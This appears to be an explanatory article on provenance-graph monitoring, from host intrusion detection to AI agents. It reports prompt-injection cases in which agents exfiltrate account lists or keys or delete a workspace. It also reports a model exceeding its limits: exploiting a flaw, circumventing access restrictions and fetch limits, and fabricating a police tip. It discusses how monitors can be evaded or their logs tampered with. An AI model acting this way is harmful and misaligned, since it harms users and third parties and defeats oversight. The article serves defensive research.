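# Provenance graphs for monitoring AI agents: lessons from host intrusion detection

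## Provenance graphs, intrusion detection and AI agents

A provenance graph is a record of activity on a computer system that shows what influenced what. Its nodes represent things such as running programs, files, network connections or messages, and each edge represents an event in which data or control passed between nodes. Security researchers have used these graphs for more than a decade in host intrusion detection, which looks for attackers in records of activity on a computer itself rather than in network traffic. Since 2025, other researchers have built similar graphs from the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Both groups want to know which earlier events led to a harmful one and what else those events affected. But agents differ from ordinary programs, and it is still unclear how much of the older field's experience applies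 to them.

### How a provenance graph works

Take an office computer. The browser downloads a file from a website and saves it to disk. The user opens the file, which turns out to be a program, and the operating system starts a new process (a running copy of a program) from it. The process reads a document of salary figures, then opens a connection to an unfamiliar address and sends data there. With an arrow for each event, pointing the way the data or control moved, the graph looks like this:

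```
website --> browser --> downloaded file --> new process --> remote address

^

|

salary document
```

If someone notices the connection to the remote address, backward tracing starts there and follows the arrows in reverse, first to the new process, then to the downloaded file and the salary document, and from the file through the browser to the website. At each node, the search keeps only events that happened before the one being traced, because a document the process opened after the transmission cannot have been sent in it. The result shows how the program got in and what it may have taken.

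Forward tracing goes from a suspected cause to its effects. Starting from the downloaded file, it reaches the process and the connection. If the process had also saved a second program to disk, the search would reach that program and everything it later changed. An investigator traces backward to find the point of entry and forward to find what needs cleaning up. Tracing is older than most of the detectors that now use it. In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen published a system that started from a single suspicious point and used operating-system logs to work out the steps that had led there.

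An arrow means only that influence was possible. The browser had probably exchanged data with dozens of sites that morning, and a strict backward search returns all of them as possible sources of the file. When such possible influences grow until nearly everything seems to depend on everything earlier, researchers call it dependency explosion.

The events come from the operating system. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) favours recorders that use the Linux Security Module interface, a set of checkpoints inside the Linux kernel that security-relevant operations must pass through. One can also rebuild a graph afterwards from ordinary audit logs, but then it is harder to be sure that the graph is complete or correct. Some recorders note what each thread inside a process did and others only what the process did, so two graphs of the same few minutes on the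 same machine can look quite different, and an analysis that is sound for one may be wrong for the other.

A provenance graph only grows, because past events do not change. It is also acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its start. To avoid a cycle when a program reads a file and then alters it, the recorder typically gives the altered file a new node. These properties make the graphs easier to work with than their size suggests, because software can put events in a partial order as they arrive and trace causes while the machine is still running.

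### Rules, baselines and long intrusions

A rule-based detector compares the graph with patterns that experts wrote beforehand. One rule might raise an alert whenever a program downloaded through a browser reads a document from a protected folder and then sends data out of the organisation. The office example matches this rule, and the analyst who receives the alert knows exactly why it was raised. However, the detector finds only what somebody thought to describe. Taint tracking is a closely related method that marks data from a chosen source and follows it wherever it goes. According to Han and colleagues, most uses of provenance in real-time security in 2018 were variations on taint tracking. They served to restrict where data could go, and little work had gone into finding intruders from outside.

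An anomaly detector builds a model of normal behaviour, called a baseline, and flags whatever departs from it far enough, so it needs no description of the attack. For graphs, Han and colleagues define the problem as finding components that differ significantly from those in a learned model of the graph. The approach depends on their explicit assumption that intrusions go together with abnormal behaviour.

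*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes a simple detector called Velox. For every edge, Velox takes the text attached to each end, which is a file path, a command line or a network address, and converts it into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A small neural network, trained on a record of benign activity, then uses those numbers to predict which type of system call (a request from a program to the operating system, such as reading a file or opening a connection) joins the two ends. The edge gets a high anomaly score if the prediction is badly wrong. Velox sets its alarm threshold automatically from data held back from training, and flags the nodes attached to edges that score above it. On the office computer, a browser contacting a website should score low, and an unknown program in the downloads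 folder opening the salary document should score high.

The rate of events can also be abnormal. Han and colleagues give the example of Dirty COW, a flaw in Linux that became public in 2016. Attacks on it flood the system with two kinds of call at once, and the graph grows at a rate rarely seen in ordinary use. But building the Linux kernel from source, which is harmless, also produces a great many events. A normal run can also contain errors that depart from the baseline and have nothing to do with an intruder. An anomaly detector catches attacks that nobody has described, but it also raises false alarms in cases like these.

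Defenders turned to graphs because of the advanced persistent threat, a skilled intruder who stays inside a system for a long time and moves through it in stages. Many older detectors treated log entries as separate points and looked for outliers among them, which works poorly when every step is permissible by itself. Han and colleagues describe an insider who wants to steal documents from a server. The insider installs a script that collects the files, and later has to send them to another machine or copy them to an external disk. The organisation may allow each of these actions, but together they amount to theft. A provenance graph links them through an unbroken chain of processes, files and network sockets, however far apart in time they occur.

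They also argue that an intruder who wants to blend in has to reproduce the structure of normal activity as well as its individual events, and has to know which parts of that structure the detector examines. They claim that if every path along which information can flow has a recorder, the graph of an intrusion must differ from that of legitimate activity. Later work on mimicry, the shaping of harmful activity to resemble normal activity, challenged this strong claim.

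Most of the evidence on how well the detectors work comes from the Transparent Computing datasets of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. These datasets contain provenance records of simulated intrusion campaigns mixed with background activity. Bilot and Pasquier examined the datasets by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes, where earlier studies had labelled thousands. They also cite criticism that the background activity is synthetic and the attacks are too conspicuous.

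Their results on these datasets complicate the case for graphs. Velox scores each edge using only the names at its two ends, yet it did as well as Orthrus, a heavier detector from the same research group that models how the graph's structure changes over time. Bilot and Pasquier had not expected names alone to reveal such campaigns, and they ask whether the datasets are realistic. Even if they are, the experiments do not establish that long chains of influence make an attack detectable. There is a stronger case for using the chains to explain an attack. Once Orthrus has flagged suspicious nodes, it follows causal links outward from them and gives the analyst a short graph of the probable attack path, which a list of oddly named files could not show.

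### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do one thing, such as read a file, run a command or send an email. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and runs the model again on all of it. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

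Everything the agent reads during the run therefore arrives through the same channel as its instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. An outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a code comment, hoping an agent will read and follow them instead of its user's task. Developers train models to resist this and build checks around them, but the model still has to tell from the text itself which parts are instructions from the user and which are data.

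A trace is the ordered record of one run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this young literature, says a trace includes the instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, operations on the agent's memory, messages between agents and the final response. Adding the relations between these items turns a trace into a provenance graph. In the survey's version, called execution provenance, some nodes represent pieces of information, such as a tool's output, and others represent events, such as the call that produced it. The edges have types because two items can be related in several ways. For example, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in the agent's memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing.

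The survey covers 71 works, of which 24 date from 2026 and only five from before 2023. Seventeen are preprints that have not been peer reviewed. These are concentrated in the areas closest to monitoring, which are runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and the recording of agent behaviour, so Wang and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about those areas.

### One repair job, two graphs

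A monitor can record an agent at two levels, and the resulting graphs are very different. Suppose one test fails in a repository, a folder holding a program's source code and its history, and a user asks a coding agent to fix the code. The agent program runs on the user's machine, and the model runs on a provider's server.

| What the agent does | Graph from its tool calls | Graph from operating-system events |
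|---|---|---|
| Receives the task | A node for the user's request | The agent program reads the user's typing and exchanges encrypted data with the provider's server |
| Runs the tests | One call, and one result with the error message | The agent program starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the runner reads hundreds of source, library and settings files |
| Opens the faulty file | One call, and one result with the file's text | The agent program reads one file |
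| Corrects the file | One call with the new text, and arrows to it from the request, the error message and the old text | The agent program writes one file |
| Tests again and reports | One call, one result and a closing message | A second shell and runner, hundreds more reads, and some text on the user's screen |

The graph from tool calls is small and close to how a person would describe the job. Tracing backward from the correction leads to the old text of the file, the error message and the user's request. The graph from operating-system events is far larger, and the same search leads to the agent program and then to every input the program had received beforehand, including encrypted traffic from the provider. The model generated the correction on another company's machine, so on the user's computer its choice of what to write appears only as bytes that arrived over the network shortly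 before the file changed.

In other respects, the larger graph holds more. "Run the tests" is a single node among the tool calls, whatever the tests do. A settings file in the repository might make the test runner start a script that contacts an outside server. The operating system's events would include the script and the connection, but the tool calls would include them only if the script printed something that the runner passed back.

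### Hijacked agents and self-directed misconduct

Now suppose the repair goes wrong, and the agent opens a file of its user's access keys and uses one of them on an outside service. This could happen in two ways. The agent might be obeying a hidden instruction in a repository comment. It would then be a hijacked agent, which is one steered by an outsider, usually through prompt injection. Alternatively, the agent might have needed a software package and used the key after the service refused it access, although its instructions forbade that. This would be self-directed misconduct, in which an agent departs from its instructions without an outsider steering it.

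The two runs may look almost the same at the level of the operating system, but they differ when traced backward. In the hijacked run, the search can reach text that an outsider wrote, the equivalent of the malicious download on the office computer. In the other run, it reaches the user's request, a refusal from the service and a file of keys. These are all legitimate, so there is no point of entry to find. The nearest counterpart in host intrusion detection is an insider who misuses access that the organisation granted.

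Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four groups of cases in which no outsider was involved. Claude, Anthropic's model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

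The form that attracted the most attention was one for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included the tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report, the page contained no description of a perpetrator. In the survey's terms, the page influenced the tip, but nothing in the run supported it.

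It is debatable whether the tip broke Claude's instructions. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but Anthropic says they "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic still lists the tip among forms that Claude should not have submitted. Working around the restriction to reach data behind a fee is a clearer case of self-directed misconduct.

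Anthropic's test logs contained a record of the tip from the first day, but nobody acted on it for more than two months. The company found the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and 81 to notify the police. The police had not known of the tip either, because it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

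Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. It considers them much less serious than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, when Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic judged in September that even in those incidents, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, acted alone and never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done.

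### The argument for borrowing

An agent's run can take the form of a provenance graph, and its harmful actions, like an intruder's, may consist of steps that look acceptable one at a time. The case for monitoring agents with the methods of host intrusion detection starts from that likeness. Spelled out, it needs six premises:

1. The record is complete and honest. Every event that matters appears in it, and neither an outsider nor the agent can remove or falsify entries.
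2. Its edges track real influence. When an arrow joins something the agent read to something it did, the reading made a difference to the action often enough for tracing to be useful.
3. Normal behaviour is stable enough to learn. What an agent does on harmless tasks this month is a fair guide to what it will do on harmless tasks next month.
4. History is kept long enough. When the last step of a harmful sequence takes place, the first step is still in the record and the detector can still connect the two.
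5. Harmful behaviour looks different from normal work, and goes on doing so when an outsider or the agent has reason to disguise it.
6. People can act on the alerts. They are few, accurate and clear enough that a reviewer can reach a decision in time, and does not succumb to alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from reviewing many alerts of which most are false.

Different uses of the graph depend on different premises. Backward tracing from a known incident and rule-based detection do not need a stable baseline, but both fail if events are missing or the graph's edges mean little. An anomaly detector meant to stop an agent before harm occurs needs all six premises to hold.

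## Whose record of an agent's actions can be trusted

Host intrusion detection treats the record of a program's actions as complete and accurate because the program does not write it. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a recorder in the kernel logs the request. With many AI agents, however, the software that runs the agent also records what the agent did.

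### The trusted recorder

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that a security analysis assumes are sound and relies on for everything else. For provenance-based detectors, it includes the kernel. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), which presents CamQuery, a framework for analysing a provenance graph on a running machine, explains that any module loaded into the kernel can read and change all of the kernel's memory, so a malicious module could corrupt the recorder. CamQuery's threat model includes attackers who install malware, gain extra privileges and try to hide their traces, but its designers assume that the whole kernel was in a trusted state when it was installed. Signed modules and remote attestation, in which another machine checks what software is running, make this assumption easier to accept. The designers treat an attacker who can alter the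 kernel's behaviour as a separate problem.

Detectors depend on this assumption because they have only the record to work from. If the intruder on the office computer deletes the event in which the browser saved the malicious download, a backward search from the stolen salary document stops before it reaches the point of entry. A forged event could lead the same search to a harmless program. Gaps do the most damage in slow intrusions, where the steps are far apart and one missing edge can disconnect them. *UNICORN* (2020), which describes a detector for such intrusions, favours recording everything from inside the kernel for this reason.

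Researchers who build provenance-based detectors usually assume that their records can be trusted. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a survey of how host detectors handle time, looked at what 38 papers on provenance-based detection say about the integrity of their evidence. In 28 of them, the researchers declare the kernel, the audit software or the logs trustworthy, rely on guarantees from the recorder, or rule tampering out of scope. None of the detectors comes with a statement of which conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records.

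*Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) defends the assumption on the grounds that an attacker's attempts to compromise the monitoring can appear in the log before they succeed. Those entries help only if they leave the machine, or somebody acts on them, before the attacker controls the log. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), which presents the ProvX system, makes the same assumption but acknowledges that it may fail in practice. Attackers may tamper with the logging or exploit its blind spots, and ProvX can then analyse only the graph it receives.

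Tamper-evident logging solves part of the problem by letting a later reader detect changes to stored records, but it cannot help with events that never reached the log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a high-performance version.

### Events that never reach the log

Such events are common under load. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier surveys mostly assumed faithful recording. They tested the open-source recorders with bursts of a known size, such as 50,000 new network connections, files or processes, and counted how many each tool captured.

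The four tools that build a provenance graph lost between 90% and 100% of events in most tests. One of them, CamFlow, captured every new process but lost about 95% of events in the other two tests and slowed those workloads by roughly half. The UNICORN paper used CamFlow as its reference recorder and credited it with strong guarantees of completeness. Only eAudit lost no events, and it writes a plain stream of events without assembling them into a graph.

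These were stress tests, and a quiet office computer may lose far less. But a coding agent that runs a large test suite can start many short processes and open hundreds of files within seconds, so recording agents this way risks similar losses.

Houssel and colleagues also found that a captured event can be wrong. If a recorder logs a system call when a program requests it, the log may differ from what the kernel then does, and an attacker can exploit the difference to hide a step. They count 282 of Linux's 407 system calls, or 69%, as exposed to this weakness. Recorders that use the Linux Security Module checkpoints resist it better, because those checkpoints run after the kernel has made its own copy of the request. A record made in the kernel is therefore more trustworthy than one made by the suspect program, but how much more depends on the recorder.

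### What the agent's software reports and what the machine observes

In the earlier example of an agent repairing a failing test, the agent program, or framework, logs a call to run the tests. The entry shows that the model requested the command, but it does not prove that a test process started, since the shell may have failed or the tool may have returned an old result. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) likewise notes that finding a source file's text in the framework's log does not establish that the operating system read the file from disk during the run.

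The operating system's record has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agent has handed work to two sub-agents, one to diagnose the failure and one to check the correction, and both run the tests within the same second. The record shows two test runners, both started by the same agent program. If one overwrites a file outside the repository, the record identifies the process that did it, but not the tool call that started it or the sub-agent that made the call.

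A log can also omit the content of an action. *LODESTONE* (2026), a system for investigating attacks from provenance graphs, gives the example of a program that wrote to a file called Address.txt. The log recorded the write but not the text, which was a Bitcoin address.

Someone responding to an alert needs both the system's record of events and the agent framework's log. According to *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an alert based on system events alone cannot show whether a suspicious action came from a legitimate request, an adversarial prompt or a model's error. The framework's log might show which it was, but a single shell command can start activity that the framework never records.

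The agent itself is a third source. Wang and colleagues, whose survey defined execution provenance, sort the edges of an agent's graph by origin. Instrumented edges come from the software that runs the agent, such as an edge from a tool call to its output. Inferred edges are judgements that a person or another model makes afterwards. Declared edges are the agent's own reports, for example that a certain document supports its answer. The survey ranks these as the weakest because an agent can cite a source that does not support the claim.

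Wang and colleagues also compare how well systems protect their records. The observability and provenance systems they reviewed have no reported tamper-evident logs, signatures or attestation. A reader therefore has to trust whoever holds the trace, which may be the company being audited.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor that does without the framework's log. It takes its evidence from two places that an agent's activity normally has to pass through, the connection to the model and the kernel. At both, it uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The method has six steps:

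1. AgentSight copies the text that passes between the agent and the model. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt this traffic on the user's machine, so it obtains the prompts and replies in readable form.
2. It records kernel events, such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only those that come from the agent program or its descendants.
3. It builds a family tree of processes. If the agent program starts a shell and the shell starts a test runner, the runner's actions belong to the agent.
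4. It looks for actions that closely follow a reply from the model, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
5. It compares the reply with the details of the system calls, looking for the same file names, web addresses or commands.
6. It gives the joined record to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

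In the repair, the model might reply with a command to run the tests, and 200 milliseconds later the agent program might start a shell with that command. The shell's parent process, start time and arguments would all link it to the model's reply.

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In one, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent obeyed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and linked the page visit to the transmission. The second model rated the run as a likely attack because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. In another case, an agent kept repeating the same faulty web search, and the monitor identified the loop. In the last, the record showed six coding agents on one project blocking one another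 by locking files.

AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the running time of three programming tasks, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. Each task was run three times with and without the monitor.

The cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues did not report how often AgentSight joins an action to the wrong reply, or how often the second model raises an alarm about a harmless run. Their claim that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong. If two sub-agents run the same test command at the same moment, each process matches both sub-agents' replies in ancestry, timing and arguments.

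### ExecWeave and the option of drawing no link

Wong and Chen are more worried about a wrong link than a missing one, because a wrong link can attribute one agent's actions to another. ExecWeave therefore keeps the agent's reports and the events observed on the machine in separate files. When it combines them into a graph, each edge keeps labels showing its source, whether it was inferred, and whether it represents a cause.

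An optional component of ExecWeave looks for the process that a reported command started. It searches from when the agent issues the command until the tool call finishes, the agent issues another command, or a time limit passes (three seconds by default), whichever comes first. ExecWeave links the command to a process only if exactly one process observed in that window has a program name or arguments that match the command. It gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 based on the type of match, but never uses the score to choose between candidates.

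In the case of the two sub-agents with identical test commands, this rule should leave the test runners unlinked. The investigator would know that one of the two had overwritten the file but would need other evidence to tell which. When ExecWeave does draw a link, it marks the link as inferred and non-causal and grades it D, the lowest grade for evidence of a known type. Any finding that relies on the link can rank no higher than D.

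Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event records for which they knew the correct links. When several processes fitted a command, ExecWeave drew no link, as intended, while a version that had to choose the nearest candidate drew false ones. When they removed the true process from the record and left one other that happened to fit, ExecWeave could link the command to that process because it was the only candidate. Wong and Chen call this error false uniqueness. A much simpler rule, based only on the program's path, did just as well on these tests, so they do not claim that their matching is more accurate than simpler methods.

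False uniqueness is a significant worry because a recorder can often miss short processes. ExecWeave's portable recorder, designed to work on Windows, macOS and Linux, takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between two snapshots. Wong and Chen measured this with 30 trials per setting. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the recorder caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 trials. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it never caught that process, and it caught one lasting about a quarter of a second in only 13 trials. The recorder also detects changes to files without identifying the process that made them.

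It also slowed all three test workloads. The median slowdown was 408.8% on the smallest (from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds), 85.2% on the middle one, and 62.3% on the largest (from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds). These workloads consisted almost entirely of file operations and short-lived processes, so the figures are not directly comparable with AgentSight's 2.9% on programming tasks. They also apply only to the portable recorder. ExecWeave has a Linux alternative that traces system calls and can attribute file operations to processes, but Wong and Chen did not include it in the controlled comparison.

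ExecWeave's one test with a real agent system was a conversation that the AutoGen framework ran with a small model on the same machine. The resulting graph had 60 nodes and 61 edges, and it linked three agents to the same framework process in the operating system's record. A recorder that worked only from the operating system would therefore have recorded one process for all three agents. AutoGen's adapter supplied the process references used to make these links, so the run did not test the rule for matching commands.

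### Graphs for several agents

*Poster: Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, proposes a joint graph for groups of agents. Their system, MAScope, collects the agents' messages and tool calls along with kernel events. It matches the messages and tool calls to the kernel events by time and by shared identifiers, such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses. It then checks the history of each file or network address against three policies: the actions should fit the user's request, confidential data should not reach unauthorised destinations, and each agent should stay within its role.

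MAScope's only published test is one case study. One agent downloads a configuration document, another uses it to update a script, and a third runs the script, which now contains injected code that sends a private key to an outside server. Each agent's step looks like ordinary work, and the messages between the agents do not show the theft. The joint graph connects the download to the altered script and the script to the transmission. Wei and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates.

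Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, tested a closely related system, AScope, on ten attack scenarios they built themselves, with records from both layers. AScope found 55 of 72 malicious nodes and raised two false alarms. It did less well on whole attack paths, recovering 13 of 23 and reporting three wrong ones. When the researchers gave the raw logs to the same language model AScope uses, without first building a graph, the F1 score for nodes fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. This score combines precision with the share of malicious nodes found.

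That is good evidence for organising the logs into a graph, but weaker evidence for the value of kernel events, because the model without the graph also had the raw logs from both layers. Cai and colleagues did not run the ten scenarios with the agents' reports alone.

Cai and colleagues tested the question more directly on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and prompt injections that has no operating-system records. AScope caught 284 of 288 successful attacks, but it also flagged 81 of the 357 runs in which the attack had failed, a false positive rate of 22.7%. They attribute this to the missing records, without which it is hard to tell an agent that merely met an injection from one that carried it out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AlignmentCheck, a competing detector, had the same evidence and the same underlying model, caught the same number of attacks, and wrongly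 flagged only 9.8% of the failed runs.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out low-level system events. Its graph, Agent-BOM, is for auditing a run afterward and has two layers. One contains what the agent has available, such as its model, tools, prompts and long-term memory. The other contains what happened in the run, divided into inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. An audit rule specifies where to start, what to look for when tracing backward and forward, and which conditions make the path a violation.

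Li and colleagues built the graph using a plugin and extra recording points in OpenClaw, a framework for agents with access to files, email and other tools. They tested it on four attack scenarios that together covered the ten risks on a widely used industry list. In one, an attacker sent a message that disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule and got the agent to store it in long-term memory. The agent retrieved the rule in a later session and deleted its own workspace. Agent-BOM traced the deletion to the memory entry and that entry to the attacker's message. It also reconstructed the attack chains in the other three scenarios, but the researchers staged all four and do not report tests on harmless runs.

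The assumption that the recorder can be trusted is harder to meet for AI agents than in host intrusion detection. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the recording points and the stored graph are all secure, and that the recording points report accurately. The reason to trust a recorder on a host is that it sits below the suspect program. Agent-BOM's recorder is instead an extension of the software that runs the suspect agent, and that agent can run commands and change files. The assumption may still hold if the operator keeps the recorder out of the agent's reach, but the design alone does not guarantee this. Similarly, ExecWeave stores a list of checksums that can reveal changes to its files, but Wong and Chen warn that this does not protect against someone who can rewrite both the files and the list.

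### Outside both records

Even when joined, the two layers cover only the user's machine. When an agent calls a remote service, the local records can show the request, the connection and the reply, but what the service did in between remains unknown unless its operator supplies a log. Anthropic's logs, for example, contained the false murder tip but could not show that it had landed in the police's spam folder. If an agent asks a cloud service to delete a customer's files and the service confirms the deletion, the confirmation is another party's report and is no stronger evidence than a framework's claim that it ran a command.

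The record also does not capture the model's reasons for acting. AgentSight describes the traffic between agent and model as a record of intent, and Agent-BOM has separate nodes for reasoning and decisions. In both cases the evidence is text that the model received or produced. Wang and colleagues point out that a written chain of reasoning is an output of the model, not an observation of the computation behind its action. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. The same doubt applies to Agent-Sentry, a monitor that relies on the agent to name the sources of its actions.

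This limits what a trace can establish about the agent that used its owner's access keys. A good joint record could show that the agent read a repository comment with hidden instructions, then opened the file of keys and started a process that contacted the outside service. But the agent might have done the same without the comment, because the service had refused it access. Even a complete and accurate record of both layers would not show whether the agent used the keys because of the comment or because of the refusal.

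## Dependency explosion on ordinary computers

Even a complete record of an ordinary program's activity does not show which inputs led to which outputs. Software that builds a provenance graph therefore cautiously assumes that each output of a process may depend on every input it received earlier. This does little harm with a program that opens one file, saves another and exits. But a browser or mail server that runs for weeks takes in thousands of inputs, and most of the resulting links are false, which produces dependency explosion.

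### 100,000 possible links from 700 events

A process that reads 500 files and writes 200 has 500 × 200 = 100,000 possible dependencies if every written file may depend on every file read. If the process was doing 50 separate jobs, each of which read 10 files and wrote 4, linking outputs only to the inputs of their own job reduces the total to 50 × 10 × 4 = 2,000. In general, *m* inputs and *n* outputs give *mn* possible dependencies, and dividing the work into *k* equal units reduces this to *mn*/*k*.

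These numbers are illustrative, and 100,000 is an upper limit. An output cannot depend on an input that arrived later, so if the jobs ran one after another, the cautious assumption would give 51,000 links, still about 25 times the true number. The false links also spread, because any program that later opens one of the 200 files inherits all of that file's supposed sources.

The log contains 700 events in either case, so dependency explosion is a different problem from log volume. A program that reads one file a million times and then writes a single result produces a large log but only one dependency. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, by Hossain, Wang and colleagues, addresses volume. Months of audit data can run to billions of records, which are slow to search. The paper's method discards events without changing what depends on what, so it keeps the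 false dependencies along with the real ones.

A small graph can also link every possible source of a leak to every possible destination. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged a theft in which an employee opened three secret files and two web pages in a text editor. The employee copied a passage from one secret file into one of the pages. The company's web server published that page, and the employee downloaded it from home. The ordinary audit log produced a graph with only 51 edges, but the graph linked all three secrets to all 38 connections the server had handled since, so an investigator could not have told from it which secret had leaked or to whom.

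### Dividing a process into units

Execution partitioning divides a long-running process into units of work and links each output only to the inputs of its own unit. BEEP, built by Lee and colleagues, bases these units on the loop that most such programs run. A mail program, for example, waits for an event, handles it, and waits again. Each pass through the loop usually handles one request, so BEEP treats each pass as a unit. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running Linux applications and found this structure in all of them.

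BEEP does not need a program's source code. It first watches the program during a few typical uses and identifies the outer loops that receive or produce data. In the Firefox browser, this reduced 25,564 loops to nine. It then looks for where one unit passes work to another through memory. When Firefox saves a download, the part that fetched the page puts a request in a queue, and another part later writes the file. If that handover were not recorded, the log would not link the file to its website. Finally, BEEP alters the program so that it reports the start of each unit and each handover to the system's audit log.

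Lee and colleagues compared the graphs from the ordinary audit log with those from BEEP:

| Question | Ordinary audit log | With BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Where did a malicious download come from? | 51 processes, 15 files, 251 connections | 10 processes, 2 files, 6 connections |
| What did an intruder affect? | 348 processes, 512 files | 4 processes, 1 file |
| Which secret leaked, and to whom? | 2 processes, 11 files, 38 connections | 2 processes, 4 files, 1 connection |
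| Where did a file come from? (average for 100 files) | 95 processes, 188 files, 201 connections | 7 processes, 18 files, 11 connections |

The intruder in the second row had edited the command shell's history file. Every shell the user opened afterwards read this file on starting, so everything the user did in those shells counted as a possible effect of the intrusion. BEEP put the reading of the history file and the user's later commands in separate units.

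In the three staged attacks, Lee and colleagues knew what had happened and could confirm that BEEP kept the true path. For the 100 files chosen at random from a day's use of a laptop, they report that the graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average, but they did not check how many of the removed links were real.

BEEP added less than 1.4% to running time and an average of 12.28% to the size of the log. Its main drawback is that someone must do training runs on every program and then modify it. Until that is done for a newly installed application, BEEP treats the whole process as one unit, and the false links return. The training runs can also miss a handover between units, which would remove a real link. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely because a program's basic workflow rarely changes. When they repeated the training on five programs, using them in much less varied ways, BEEP still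 found the same loops and enough of the handovers to connect the units correctly.

### Taint tracking and ProTracer

The most detailed form of taint tracking follows data through a program's individual instructions, and could show that a sentence on the published web page came from one particular secret file. But in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar (2020) say that it slows programs down by a factor of two to ten. They also saw no sign that software vendors planned to ship applications with the necessary tracking code.

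Detailed tracking can also miss real influence. Suppose a program reads a password and writes "yes" or "no" depending on whether it is correct. The answer depends on the password, but none of the password's characters are copied into it. Many taint trackers have difficulty with this kind of dependence because ignoring it loses real links, while marking everything the program writes after such a choice creates many false links again.

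ProTracer (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) is a compromise that uses fewer computing resources. It marks whole units and whole files, so it is no more precise than BEEP, whose units it uses. When a unit reads a file or receives data from the network, ProTracer adds a label for that source to the unit's set. It writes a log entry, with the labels attached, only when something leaves the unit, such as data saved to disk or sent over the network. It clears the set when the program starts a new unit. In one example, a user clicks on a link to a PDF, views the document and saves it. This produces 15 events, of which ProTracer needs to log only two.

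ProTracer's improvement over BEEP is mostly in the volume of data. Over a day of simulated use by five people, its logs averaged 13 megabytes, or 1.28% of the size of BEEP's. In five staged attacks, BEEP's graphs had about 1.8 to 4.5 times as many nodes as ProTracer's, but both systems found the same numbers of outside sources and processes in each attack. BEEP's units had already removed the false sources, and ProTracer also removed intermediate steps. ProTracer added less than 7% to the running time of servers and less than 5% to that of ordinary applications.

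ProTracer also has BEEP's weaknesses. A program without a suitable loop still counts as one unit, and a missed handover still breaks the path. ProTracer may miss further links because it ignores files that a program opens at startup and shares among its units, such as a web server's activity log. These files would otherwise connect every request to every other. However, Lee and colleagues had warned that excluding configuration and log files is generally unsafe, because an attacker can use them to pass information.

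### Suspicion that fades as it spreads

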